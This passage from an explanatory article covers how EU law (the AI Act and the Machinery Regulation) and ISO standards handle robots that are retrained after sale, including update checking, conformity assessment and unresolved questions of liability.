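Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces the monotonicity rule, so the full set of five layers remains untested. They also find that existing safeguards largely do not account for errors in the robot's model of its own body, and these errors can make every check that relies on simulation give wrong results. They find no benchmark that tests whether a humanoid can improve from its own experience while its surroundings and body change.

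One suggestion is to have software check proposed updates against written safety standards. It is modelled on ShieldAgent, which checks the actions of software agents and catches about 90 per cent of violations. A robot version with the same detection rate would miss about one violation in ten, so the fleet would still need physical limits and staged release.

### What European law requires

Two articles in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) address high-risk AI systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15 requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as when a success detector's mistakes end up in the next round's training data. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes that the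 provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For the drawer robot, such a plan might permit monthly retraining on new drawers, as long as pulling force and success on old tasks stay within stated limits.

Neither article now applies directly to AI in machinery, including most industrial robots. This year the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament adopted an amendment that moved machinery into a group of products regulated mainly by sector laws. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer by EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

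The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The rule on feedback loops should therefore return in some form, along with duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Article 43 is not on the list, so it is unclear whether makers of learning machines will get the same option of having changes assessed in advance. The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so planned retraining might fall outside it. However, the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk.

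The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of these cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. A learned vision system that stops the arm when a person comes near could fall into one of those two categories. A policy that only opens drawers might not, especially if a separate controller handles the safety limits, even though retraining that policy could make the robot more dangerous.

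The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing and certification company Intertek notes in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025). The term could cover only machines that learn after sale. Intertek favours a broader reading, in which a model with fixed parameters may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. That reading would probably include a robot whose policy stays frozen between updates. But Intertek sells assessments and doesn't make the rules, so regulators or courts may take a narrower view.

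### What the manufacturer still has to decide

Technical standards usually turn such general duties into specific tests. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. ISO has also been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively, as humanoids do. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that existing robot-safety standards are written for machines whose behaviour stays the same after certification, and don't cover how to recertify one that changes.

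EU standards for AI in machinery are not yet available either, according to EUROGIP. Until they are, manufacturers may rely on standards for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still assess risks using current technical standards and, to avoid liability, take account of the current state of science and technology. It may therefore become harder for a company to defend skipping tests on old tasks, now that researchers have shown how badly retraining can harm performance on them.

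The manufacturer has to decide, and be able to justify, how many trials a retrained policy needs, how much loss on an old task is acceptable, how many robots should receive the update first, and what should trigger a rollback, because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation don't specify these. Nguyen and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the manufacturer or the operator is responsible if a retrained robot injures someone. They argue that settling this will require records of what each update changed and a standard for judging the change.
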